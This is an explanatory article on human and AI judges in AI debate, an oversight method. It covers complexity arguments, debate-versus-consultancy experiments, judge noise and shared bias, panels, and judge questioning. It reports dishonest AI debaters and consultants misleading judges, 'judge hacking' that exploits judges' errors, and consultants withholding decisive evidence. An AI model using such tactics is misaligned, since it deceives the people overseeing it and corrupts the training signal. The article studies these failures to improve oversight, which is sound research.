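# Judges in AI debate: asking questions, training, blinding and voting in panels

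## What does the judge do in an AI debate?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and picks one. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI system. Developers can use the verdicts to train the debaters by rewarding the winner, and over many debates the systems learn to argue in whatever way wins. The judge's habits therefore affect later debates too. For example, if the judge tends to favor confident prose, the debaters will learn to write more confidently.

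Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. They wanted a way to teach AI systems human goals on tasks too complicated for a person to judge unaided. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the paper compared the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. Jurors know less than the experts but may still be able to judge who has the better argument.

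The judge's role is more delicate on moral questions, because two careful people can hear the same arguments and still disagree. The verdict can therefore depend on who is judging as well as on the arguments. The rules for the judge affect how much each matters, and some also give the debaters new ways to manipulate the judge.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

The 2018 paper illustrates the idea with a choice of holiday. One AI system, Alice, recommends Alaska. Her opponent, Bob, recommends Bali, which is warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither side believes another statement would change the judge's mind. The judge has to follow only this one line of objections, rather than compare every possible destination. If both debaters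 are good, each raises the objection most likely to win, so the line they argue is also evidence about the arguments they don't make.

Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a computer program H that can do only quick calculations. Working alone, H can answer a question q only if the answer is quick to compute (the class of problems called P). If an AI system may give it a hint x, H can also check answers it could never have found (NP). If an opponent may then respond with any y, the first system wins only if it has an x that makes H rule in its favor for every possible y: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation runs.

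In a debate about how many primes lie below some enormous number, the judge has little to do. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. They repeat this process on the half Bob chose, and keep going until a single number remains. The judge does some addition and subtraction along the way, then checks whether that number is prime.

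The result is offered only as an analogy. The judge in the proof is limited but never makes a mistake, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) adds that early work assumed an AI system that could solve the hard problem, and argues that research on such oversight should centre on learning.

With real judges, debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to defend a false story at whichever point the opponent chooses to attack. They acknowledge that whether this is hard enough is an empirical question. There are known exceptions. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points to obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are very hard to find, and concludes that in some debate games honesty can be intractably harder than deception.

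The claim also depends on the judge responding to a good refutation. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) say that debate makes strong judges better and could make weak or prejudiced ones worse, with a threshold somewhere in between. They offer the threshold as an intuition and say they don't know which side of it people fall on. Extra argument can make up for some of a judge's weakness, at least in one setting. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used an AI judge's verdicts to train the debaters. A deliberately weakened judge that also read a rebuttal from the first debater was nearly as accurate as the standard judge without the rebuttal.

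### One debate, step by step

Take a moral dispute. A patient with a serious infection refuses to tell his wife. May his doctor tell her? One debater argues that the doctor may, and the other that the doctor must keep the confidence. Under the rules of Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the debate would run like this:

1. The judge reads the question and writes down a starting probability for each answer, say 60% for telling the wife.
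2. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge receives the two together, because liars often need longer to write and the delay would give them away.
3. The judge comments, asks questions and states new probabilities, which both debaters can see.
4. One debater replies, then the other.
5. The judge either stops, in which case the current probabilities become the verdict, or accepts a small penalty and goes on to another round.

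Michael and colleagues score the judge by log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. A judge who continues twice and ends at 80% on the right answer scores about −0.42. The same confidence in the wrong answer scores about −2.42, which gives the judge a reason to report doubts honestly. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to that debater's side.

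Other researchers give the judge less to do. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tests a basic version in which the debaters argue for three rounds and the judge just reads the transcript. It treats *interactive debate*, where the judge may comment or ask questions after each round, as a separate procedure. Both teams also assign the debaters their sides, whereas in the 2018 proposal the systems choose their own answers and may agree, so that neither has to lie.

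Researchers usually test whether the opponent adds anything by comparing debate with *consultancy*. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may question the system. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where a single system learns to please a person who can't always tell true from false. In the doctor's case, the judge would hear only the argument for silence or only the argument for telling.

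Judges have mostly been more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. In Michael and colleagues' study, human debaters argued about a short story that the judge could not read, and judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Khan and colleagues used AI debaters on the same kind of question, and human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. More recently, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve with consultancy.

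The results of the short-story experiments may not apply to the doctor's dilemma, because the debaters in those experiments had a text that was hidden from the judge. Carro and colleagues note that when earlier researchers removed this advantage, debate no longer consistently beat a judge answering directly. The doctor's dilemma looks more like the experiments without a hidden text. The debaters may know more than the judge about infections or medical law, but they have no text that contains the answer to what the doctor ought to do.

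### What the organisers have to decide

Whoever sets up the debate about the doctor has four choices to make about the judge.

The organisers of a debate decide whether the judge may ask questions. A judge who wonders whether the doctor has already urged the patient to come clean could then just ask, but the question would also show both debaters what the judge cares about. The organisers could train judges by letting them practise on cases with known answers, or by teaching them to notice when a debater quietly changes the meaning of "harm". They also choose what to hide, which is called *blinding*. They might keep the patient's nationality from the judge, or the judge's opinions from the debaters. Michael and colleagues show the debaters the judge's probabilities after every round, whereas Carro and colleagues record what judges believe beforehand and keep it from the debaters. Finally,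 either one person or a *panel* can decide. A panel needs rules for how to handle a split vote, such as four to three, and whether members talk before voting.

Irving and colleagues proposed several of these options in their 2018 paper, in case ordinary people turn out to believe whatever they want to hear. They suggest taking a majority vote of randomly chosen judges, giving better judges more weight, changing the instructions, and teaching the judges.

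### Where bad verdicts come from

Suppose the judge decides that the doctor must stay silent. What might have gone wrong?

The judge may have sided with silence because they treat a promise as close to sacred, while most other people would have put the wife's health first. This is *moral idiosyncrasy*, the part of a verdict that comes from one judge's personal values and would change with another judge. The verdict may instead reflect random variation within one judge, who was tired, skimmed the last reply and would have decided the other way on another day. Or it may reflect *shared bias*, a mistake nearly everyone would have made because the debater for silence sounded calmer and people tend to trust calm speakers.

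Researchers do not always distinguish between the reasons human judges err or disagree. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda groups idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots together as systematic human error. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, separates "biased and context-sensitive judgement" from "plural and contested values". These distinctions matter a great deal when considering whether to add judges.

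Random variation is easy to reduce. Judges get tired at different times, so the effects mostly cancel out across a panel, and asking the same judge again on another day would also help. Adding judges also reduces the influence of any one judge's unusual moral views, provided that the organisers draw them from a varied pool. The verdict still depends on the mixture of values in that pool, though, and somebody chose the pool. An unusual verdict is also not necessarily wrong, since Irving and Askell expect some moral disagreements to persist even after people have reflected as well as they can.

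Shared bias survives any number of judges who have it. *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, gives a formula that shows why. Let each of K judges be wrong with probability ε, and let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of the panel's error is then proportional to

(1/K) · ε(1 − ε) · [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

If each judge is wrong 30% of the time, the variance of a single judge's vote is 0.21. Averaging the votes of nine judges with unrelated errors reduces the variance to about 0.02. If their errors correlate at 0.5, it falls only to about 0.12, and no panel of any size can bring it below 0.105. Adding judges also leaves the average judge's error rate at 30%. If a bias pushes that rate above half, a larger panel with otherwise independent errors will reach the wrong majority more reliably.

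Irving concludes in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) that sampling more human answers is enough to correct for noise, but if people are systematically wrong about a question, the procedure has to find different questions to ask them.

Debaters have an incentive to look for the errors that don't cancel. A small experiment in the 2018 paper illustrates this. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, which an honest and a dishonest debater took turns revealing. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% with debate. Its mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the lies that still succeeded in debate were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. Ten copies of that classifier would all have accepted the same fake 8. Winning by exploiting a judge's errors instead of having the better case is now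 called *judge hacking*.

### Scoring a verdict without an answer key

All the accuracy figures above depend on *ground truth*, an answer that the experimenters know and the judge does not. Carro and colleagues, for instance, wrote a hundred pairs of statements, one true and one false, and counted how often judges picked the true one. The scoring rule of Michael and colleagues uses the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, so it can't be applied to the doctor example, where there is no known correct answer. Irving and Askell noted early on that debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth, and that nobody can measure whether it worked on those questions.

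Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as agreement between judges. Khan and colleagues cut their human judges from 30 to 21 partly based on how well they agreed with one another, so as to avoid using the answer key. Agreement is easy to measure, and low agreement suggests that the verdict depends on who is judging. High agreement is weaker evidence, because it can come from a shared bias as easily as from a good argument. On a moral question, selecting judges for agreement may also remove a dissenter who noticed something the others missed.

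Another substitute is stability, which experimenters can test by changing something irrelevant and seeing whether the verdict changes. Irving and Askell take their example from a hiring experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out about 5,000 résumés with randomly assigned names, some typical of white and some of Black Americans. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a reply, but most people would agree that the name should not decide it. The same test works on the doctor's case if the experimenters change the patient's name or let the other debater speak last. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), one of the few experiments on subjective questions, found that taking turns significantly favours whoever speaks second. However, somebody must first decide what counts as irrelevant. The patient's name surely does, but people who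 disagree about the case will also disagree about whether his age matters, or whether it matters that he caught the infection through an affair. Stability also doesn't guarantee good judgment, since a judge who answers "never tell" in every case is perfectly stable.

The remaining substitute is resistance to rhetoric, meaning that the verdict should not simply follow the better speaker. Khan and colleagues have a measure of persuasiveness that could be used to test this without an answer key. Two debaters argue a set of questions, swap answers and argue them again, and whoever wins more than half the time overall is the more persuasive. But in their own experiments, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, so a judge whom skilled debaters cannot sway may also be unmoved by good arguments. Ratings of argument quality don't resolve this problem either. In the experiment on subjective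 questions, AI debaters were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed, but their arguments against their own beliefs got higher quality ratings.

A panel of like-minded people who always vote for silence would pass all of these tests. The comments under Irving's post contain a partial solution. A reader asked how anyone could check the human error rate on questions without known answers. The reply was that more resources sometimes produce better answers, so experimenters could compare quick verdicts with those of expert teams who had far more time. In the doctor's case, that would catch errors caused by haste or ignorance, but probably not errors that the experts would also make.

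Results from factual experiments still partly apply. The doctor's case includes factual disputes, such as how easily the infection spreads and whether patients stop confiding in doctors who reveal what they are told, and a judge can be clearly right or wrong about those. A judge who is swayed by a confident tone on these questions will probably also be swayed by it on questions of duty. But scores on factual questions don't measure whether a judge correctly weighs a promise against the wife's health.

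## How much does the verdict depend on who judges?

A judge's influence is easiest to measure in a factual dispute about which people already hold strong opinions. The experimenters know the right answer, so they can see whether judges who start with opposite beliefs reach the same verdict.

### Judges who start from opposite beliefs

Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19 and climate change. For the COVID claims, they surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. The claims were fairly specific, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones.

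Each judge first called a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Over three rounds, the judge read the AI's arguments and wrote comments on them, then judged the claim again. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued both sides in the debates, and a single copy acted as the consultant. The AIs could quote from a set of web pages, some reliable and some misleading, which the judges could not open. Carro and colleagues point out that without the first answer, nobody can tell what a judge learned from the debate and what the judge already knew.

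Across the two topics, judges did 4 to 10% better with debate, which gives them two opposing advisers, than with consultancy, which gives them one. On the COVID claims, the advantage of debate was 15.2% for mainstream judges and about a third of that, 4.7%, for sceptics. Sceptics who had started out wrong did move towards the right answer.

It is less certain whether debate closed the gap between the groups. After a consultancy, mainstream judges did worse than sceptics, with odds of a correct verdict 0.70 times as high. After a debate, their odds were 1.10 times as high, which the researchers describe as virtually identical accuracy. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 1.71, so if sceptics were right 70% of the time, mainstream judges could have been right anywhere from 62% to 80% of the time. The test of whether debate changed the gap was also inconclusive (p = 0.13).

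The researchers chose the 51 people who judged the COVID debates from the 68 who had already judged consultancies, selecting them for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. Some of debate's advantage over consultancy may therefore come from the judges' extra practice and the way they were selected.

The confidence ratings are a little more reassuring, because judges started from nearly the same point in both procedures. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth (lower is better), improved from 0.272 to 0.231 over a debate. It worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 over a consultancy, in which they heard a single adviser. A judge who answered "50%" to everything would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after a consultancy.

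Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges with personas. They gave GPT-4o the age, politics, religion and COVID beliefs of real participants, and it judged debates with 78.5% accuracy when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%. This is encouraging for getting accurate verdicts but a problem for simulating how verdicts vary from person to person, because the AI judges with personas were more accurate than the people they imitated. On debates, they agreed with the human judges 66.1% of the time, slightly less than the AI judges without personas did. Two judges with 70% and 78% accuracy would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were completely unrelated. The personas therefore seem to capture little of what makes one person's verdict differ from another's.

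Judges differ in skill as well as in belief. In the short-story experiments of Michael and colleagues, the top half of judges were each right in at least 90% of the debates between humans, and the best two made no mistakes in their combined 36 debates. Some of this is luck, since some judges would score above average by chance even if all were equally skilled. If the best two judged 18 debates each, a judge with the average accuracy of 84% would have about a 4% chance of matching either one's perfect record. Organisers can find out who the better judges are on factual questions, but not on subjective ones, where prior beliefs may matter most. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports that the judge's prior beliefs play a significant role on subjective questions, although its judges were all AI systems.

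### When all the judges lean the same way

Judges can also agree because something has influenced them all in the same direction. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied what happens when people know an AI system's answer before they check it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give that evidence more weight.

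They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and concerned contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each one, a participant

1. gave a starting probability for each answer,
2. read the answer and explanation of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always,
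3. revised the probabilities,
4. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, and
5. gave final probabilities.

Half the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to check its answer. The suggestions didn't help. Participants were right 73% of the time with them and 74% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 itself was right on 75% of the questions, so a participant who copied its answers would have done about as well as one who spent 20 minutes on research.

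More worryingly, participants' average confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers rose after they did their research. One participant found nothing that specifically disputed the AI's answer and concluded that it must be correct.

The participants became more sure of GPT-4's wrong answers after looking into them, which suggests bias. A person who weighed evidence correctly would, on average, become less sure of a wrong answer, or at worst stay equally sure. Some extra confidence does seem sensible when a source is usually right and a search finds nothing against it, and the participants did respond to the evidence, since they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. Poor guidance may have contributed. Legal, medical and language experts looked at the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and thought only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert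 towards the right answer.

A smaller preliminary experiment came closer to a debate than the main one, which did not include any debate. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult questions while chatting with an older OpenAI model, and showed half of them a short AI-written argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, which was significantly less often, and those who also saw both arguments were right 73% of the time. Seeing both arguments may have stopped people from doing worse than the AI, but it did not help them do better. The researchers note that they did not test debates with several turns, and that their results reveal little about the promise of such methods in general.

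If every judge of the doctor's case had already heard that a respected AI system recommends silence, their verdicts would probably be more alike but no better. A debater's style can also push judges in the same direction. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 369 people that rhetorical devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them.

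### The luck of the draw in asylum courts

To measure how much a value-laden verdict depends on the judge, researchers need similar cases to be assigned to different judges at random. American immigration courts come close to this, because each court generally assigns its cases to its judges at random. In an asylum case, the applicant argues for protection, a government lawyer usually argues against it, and a single judge decides. The decision is partly factual, such as whether the applicant is telling the truth, and partly evaluative, such as how much mistreatment amounts to persecution.

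The best-known study is *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by the law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag. They compared judges in the same court who heard asylum applicants of the same nationality. In Miami, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Female judges granted asylum in 53.8% of cases and male judges in 37.3%.

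The Miami figures are the extremes of one court, so they exaggerate the difference between two typical judges. The generous judge may also have had stronger cases. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to allow for this in a 2016 report by estimating how an applicant with average characteristics would fare before different judges. The chance of success varied by 47 percentage points for those who applied for asylum on their own initiative, and by 57 points for those who applied as a defence against deportation. Statistical controls can't capture everything about a case, such as how believable a witness was. But random assignment should spread those differences fairly evenly among judges, so they are unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 points.

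In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (2017), Dunn, Sagun and colleagues predicted outcomes with 80% accuracy on the day a case opened, using only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality. Some of that accuracy doesn't depend on who judges. Most applications fail, so always predicting "denied" would be right more than half the time, and nationality is legitimate evidence because some countries are more dangerous than others. Even so, outcomes were largely predictable before anyone had presented an argument.

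### Three ways in which judges differ

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, distinguishes three kinds of variation in judgments. *Level noise* is a judge's general leaning. A judge who rejects nearly every Colombian applicant, for example, might reject nearly everyone. *Pattern noise* is a judge's particular reactions to certain kinds of case, so the same judge might instead be average overall but especially sceptical about Colombia. *Occasion noise* is variation from day to day, so an applicant might be rejected because the judge was having a bad day.

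This example uses invented numbers to show how the split works. Three judges each read debates about two medical secrets. In one, a patient hides an infection from his wife. In the other, a patient hides a hereditary disease from her sister, who may carry the same gene. Each judge reads each debate twice, months apart, and gives the probability, as a percentage, that the doctor is allowed to tell the wife or sister.

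| Judge | Infection, first reading | Infection, second reading | Hereditary disease, first reading | Hereditary disease, second reading | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75 | 65 | 65 | 75 | 70 |
| Ben | 65 | 75 | 35 | 25 | 50 |
| Chloe | 45 | 35 | 15 | 25 | 30 |

The infection case averages 60 and the hereditary case averages 40. This is a difference between the cases, and it may be justified, so it doesn't count as variation between judges.

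The last column shows each judge's general leaning. Ana is 20 points more willing than average to let doctors tell, and Chloe is 20 points less willing. The variance of the three leanings is (20² + 0² + 20²)/3, or about 267.

Ben has no general leaning, so he should give the cases their average ratings of 60 and 40, but he averages 70 and 30. Perhaps he cares strongly about preventing infection and thinks that people have a right not to know about their genes. Ana's leaning should lead her to average 80 and 60, but she averages 70 for both. Chloe averages 40 and 20, exactly as expected from her leaning. Four of the six averages are therefore 10 points from the expected figure, which gives a variance of 400/6, or about 67.

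Finally, every reading is 5 points above or below that judge's own average for the case, which adds a variance of 25. The total variance is about 358, of which judges' general leanings make up 74%, their reactions to particular kinds of case 19%, and day-to-day variation 7%.

If a rating above 50 counts as a verdict of "tell", the verdicts in this table change with the judge but not with the day. Ana and Ben would let the doctor warn the wife, and Chloe would not. Only Ana would let the doctor warn the sister. Ben's overall average would not have shown how differently he treats the two cases.

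Real judges' reactions to particular cases can matter more than in this example. *Noise* reports a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges each proposed sentences for the same 16 imaginary defendants. The average sentence was 7 years, and two judges who considered the same defendant differed by 3.8 years on average. Differences in the judges' general severity and in their reactions to particular cases contributed equally to this disagreement, each with a standard deviation of about 2.4 years. But each judge saw each case only once, so the figure for reactions to particular cases also includes day-to-day variation. To separate the two, experimenters would have to show judges the same case again after they had forgotten it.

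Outside experiments, judges don't hear the same asylum case twice, so researchers have to look for indirect signs that a judge's decisions vary from day to day. In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue found that asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had just approved the previous one, apparently because a run of approvals felt wrong to them. This effect is small compared with the differences between judges. Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian reported in 2019 that immigration judges granted asylum less often on hot days, but Holger Spamann (2022) traced the result to errors in the data and the choice of years, and found no such effect in a sample covering three decades.

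These studies all look at professionals working under a shared body of law, and the judges in an AI debate may differ more, or less. An organiser could find out with a small study of a few dozen moral debates, using several judges for each and some repeat readings. This would be useful because the three kinds of variation call for different remedies. A second reading by the same judge helps only with day-to-day variation. Knowing Chloe's average would let the organisers allow for her general caution, but would not help them with Ben.

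### Is disagreement between judges a fault?

Some of this variation may not be a problem. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls gives several reasons why careful people can reach different moral conclusions without anyone being irrational. The evidence is complicated, people weigh the same considerations differently, moral concepts are vague in borderline cases, and each person's experience shapes how they see a case. On this view, Ana and Chloe are both doing their job well. Training them until they always agreed might only teach them both one side's opinion.

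Stephen Legomsky accepted in *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice* (2007) that the disparities in asylum decisions were troubling. But he argued that some inconsistency is unavoidable when people exercise judgment, and that attempts to remove it can undermine judges' independence.

A verdict can be reasonable and still arbitrary. Suppose two wives are in the same position, and their husbands' doctors submit the same question and hear the same debate. Ana judges the first case and decides that the wife should be warned. Chloe judges the second and decides against a warning, and that wife is infected. Both judges can give respectable reasons for their verdicts, but the only explanation for why the second wife wasn't warned when the first was is that Chloe was on duty that day. Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors object to asylum decisions on much the same grounds, and they don't need to show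 which judge was right.

Assigning judges at random is hard to defend as a fair lottery. People accept lotteries when claims are equally strong and there isn't enough for everyone, but warnings for wives are not scarce, and nobody would accept a doctor who openly tossed a coin to decide whether to give one. When the judges' leanings decide the case, choosing a judge at random has a similar effect, though the written reasons make the role of chance harder to see.

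I think the reply succeeds, but it doesn't apply to all variation equally.

Day-to-day variation in Ana's verdicts has no defence, because she holds the same values on Monday as on Thursday. When judges have settled differences in values, the objection is that the draw decides whose values determine the verdict. Organisers can meet this objection without making judges think alike, by letting both Ana and Chloe count towards the verdict.

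The importance of who judges also depends on what the verdict is for. If it settles one patient's case, the choice of judge can decide the outcome. If developers use thousands of verdicts to train debaters, Ana's and Chloe's leanings partly offset each other, provided that the debaters can't tell who is judging. The debaters then learn to persuade the pool of judges as a whole, so who judges any single debate matters much less.

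## Does letting judges ask questions improve their verdicts?

Khan and colleagues compared interactive debate, in which the judge can question the debaters between rounds, with debate without questions. Human judges did no better when they could ask questions, and AI judges did worse, although there are good reasons to expect interactive debate to improve verdicts.

### What a judge can gain by asking

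In the doctor's case, suppose one debater argues that the doctor may break a confidence to prevent "serious harm". The judge can't tell whether that includes an infection that a week of tablets would cure, so the judge asks. A narrow definition might not cover the danger to the wife. If the debater gives a broad one, the opponent can point out that it would let doctors reveal a great many secrets. If nobody asks, the debater can use the broad meaning when describing the danger to the wife and the narrow one when reassuring the judge about other patients.

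Questions from the judge also make it harder for a debater to dodge a point. Suppose the wife is a patient of the same doctor and asks him whether she is at risk. The other debater asks the one arguing for silence what the doctor should say, and the answer is a paragraph about trust in medicine. If the judge can't ask questions, the exchange may end there. A judge who can ask questions can follow up by asking whether the doctor should lie to her, and a second evasion would suggest that the debater has no good answer.

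Perhaps most usefully, the judge can direct the debate to the premise that will decide the verdict. For example, a judge may think that the doctor should keep the secret unless the wife has no other way of finding out. If the debaters have spent two rounds on the value of promises, and the judge has already made up their mind about that, the judge can tell them so and ask whether a health department could warn the wife without naming her husband. The next round then addresses a question that could change the verdict, although the debaters have also learned what this judge cares about and may exploit it.

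Finally, a judge who thinks aloud lets the debaters correct the judge's mistakes. Michael and colleagues reproduce a debate about why a spy in a short story sold weapons. The judge complained that one debater's evidence didn't mention weapons. The debater replied that it described a cache of small arms, and the judge apologised. The judge's confidence in that debater's correct answer rose from 30% to 60% and then to 99%. A judge who read silently might never have noticed the mistake. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such corrections happen. But judges often need them. In 38% of the wrong verdicts after debates between humans, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater.

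### Two experiments with hidden stories

The two main experiments with human judges date from 2023 and early 2024. Both used science fiction stories that were hidden from the judge.

In Michael and colleagues' version, the judge and the debaters could each write up to 750 characters per turn. A debater could use up to 250 of those characters for word-for-word quotations, which the software marked as genuine. A consultant could write twice as much as a debater, so the judge had the same maximum amount to read per round in both procedures.

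| Who argued | Procedure | Verdicts | Correct | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Humans | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

When humans argued, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Debates also had 68% as many rounds as consultancies, but the reduction in reading was smaller because debaters wrote more per round than consultants. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average characters per round gives about 3,600 characters for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy.

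Debate's advantage is clearer in the judges' scores, which include the small penalty for each extra round. They averaged −0.89 for debates between humans and −1.24 for human consultancies. A judge who gave each answer a 50% probability and stopped immediately would have scored −1, so judges of human consultancies would, on average, have scored better without hearing the consultant.

These results can't show whether questions help, because the judges could ask them in all four conditions. Michael and colleagues tried some debates without judge interaction in their pilot, where the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. They thought these debates went worse. Judges were sometimes left with basic confusions, debaters kept repeating the same points, and honest debaters stopped too soon because they overestimated how convincing they had been. But these are impressions, with no accuracy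 figures.

They also point to earlier experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, which used questions from the same collection but did not let judges interact with the debaters. Those experiments found no significant benefit from debate. But the debates also lasted only one or two turns, and the judges had 90 seconds to skim the story. Any of these differences might explain the result.

Khan and colleagues directly compared debates with and without questions from the judge. In the interactive version of their three-round debates, a human judge could speak after each of the first two rounds. The researchers collected 953 verdicts from 21 people on 47 questions, split about equally between debate and consultancy, each with and without the judge's questions. Judges were right more often after debate than after consultancy in both versions, but their accuracy after a debate was 88% whether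 or not they could ask questions. The researchers call this surprising because questions let judges direct the debate to whatever they are most unsure about.

The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 240 verdicts in each condition, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly 6 percentage points, so questions might have raised or lowered accuracy by 5 points without the experiment detecting it.

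The researchers' analysis of the errors may explain why questions had so little effect. In 67% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. A judge who hasn't read the story can ask for better evidence but doesn't know which passage to ask for. Debaters ignoring the judge contributed to only 5% of the wrong verdicts, although that figure includes debates in which the judge couldn't ask anything. Answering questions may also have weakened the debaters' main arguments, because their replies counted towards a limit of 150 words per round. The instructions told debaters to answer in whatever way most supported their own side.

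Khan and colleagues tested several AI judges, and all of them were less accurate when the debaters had been questioned between rounds. The debates covered 400 questions about stories, and GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's strongest model, questioned both debaters. All the judges read the same transcripts, so most were reading another model's questions, and their results don't show whether asking one's own questions helps. Longer transcripts may have been part of the problem, since weaker AI judges also became less accurate when debates ran beyond two rounds.

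In another comparison, AI judges' confidence matched their accuracy better than usual when they read debates in which a human had asked the questions. The researchers suspect that the AI judges were taking cues from the human's remarks. If so, a judge's questions can influence other judges who read them, because they hint at what the questioner thinks.

These results describe AI systems that are now several generations old, and newer judges can respond to debate differently from one another. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.068). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to how developers would use debate in training. A weaker judge sees a problem, a stronger model's answer and a critic's argument, and its judgment serves as a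 reward for the stronger model. These newer experiments measure the value of debate as a whole, so Khan and colleagues' comparison is better evidence about the value of questions.

### Why questions don't rescue consultancy

Questions seem to be a poor substitute for an opponent. In consultancy, the judge can question the consultant at length but hears no opposing side. Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment used more rounds with human consultants than with human debaters, but consultants who argued for the wrong answer still fooled them 40% of the time.

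The usual problem was that the judge couldn't get the important evidence out of the consultant. This contributed to 52% of the wrong verdicts after human consultancies in Michael and colleagues' study and to 74% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies in Khan and colleagues'. A dishonest consultant quotes the passages that seem to help and leaves out the ones that would settle the matter. When the judge's questions turn up nothing, the judge can't tell an honest consultant from one who is hiding evidence well.

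Careful questioning can lead a judge to the right answer, but it is slow. In one consultancy about a story called *Muck Man*, the judge had to decide why people would have their bodies altered for life on other planets. The consultant argued, wrongly, that the main benefit was superhuman powers. After five replies, the judge was 75% sure that the consultant was right. The judge then noticed a gap between two quotations and asked for the missing text. The consultant supplied the words around the important phrase but left out the phrase itself. The judge insisted, and learned that hardly anyone in the story wanted the alteration, which is why the companies recruited convicts. After nine replies, the judge was 90% sure of the right answer, which was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences. Michael and colleagues describe this success as atypical. In a debate, an opponent who had read the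 story could have quoted the phrase in the first round.

Their judges also worked out other tactics, such as describing a plausible story for the opposite answer and seeing whether the consultant could disprove it. They warned that asking directly for evidence on the other side might fail, because a dishonest consultant could reply that there was none.

Some of these tactics depend on a fixed text with gaps that the judge can see, and the doctor's case has no such text. A judge who hears only the consultant arguing for silence might ask sensible questions about promises, trust and the law, but never think to ask whether the wife is pregnant. An opponent could raise that question even if the judge didn't suspect it mattered.

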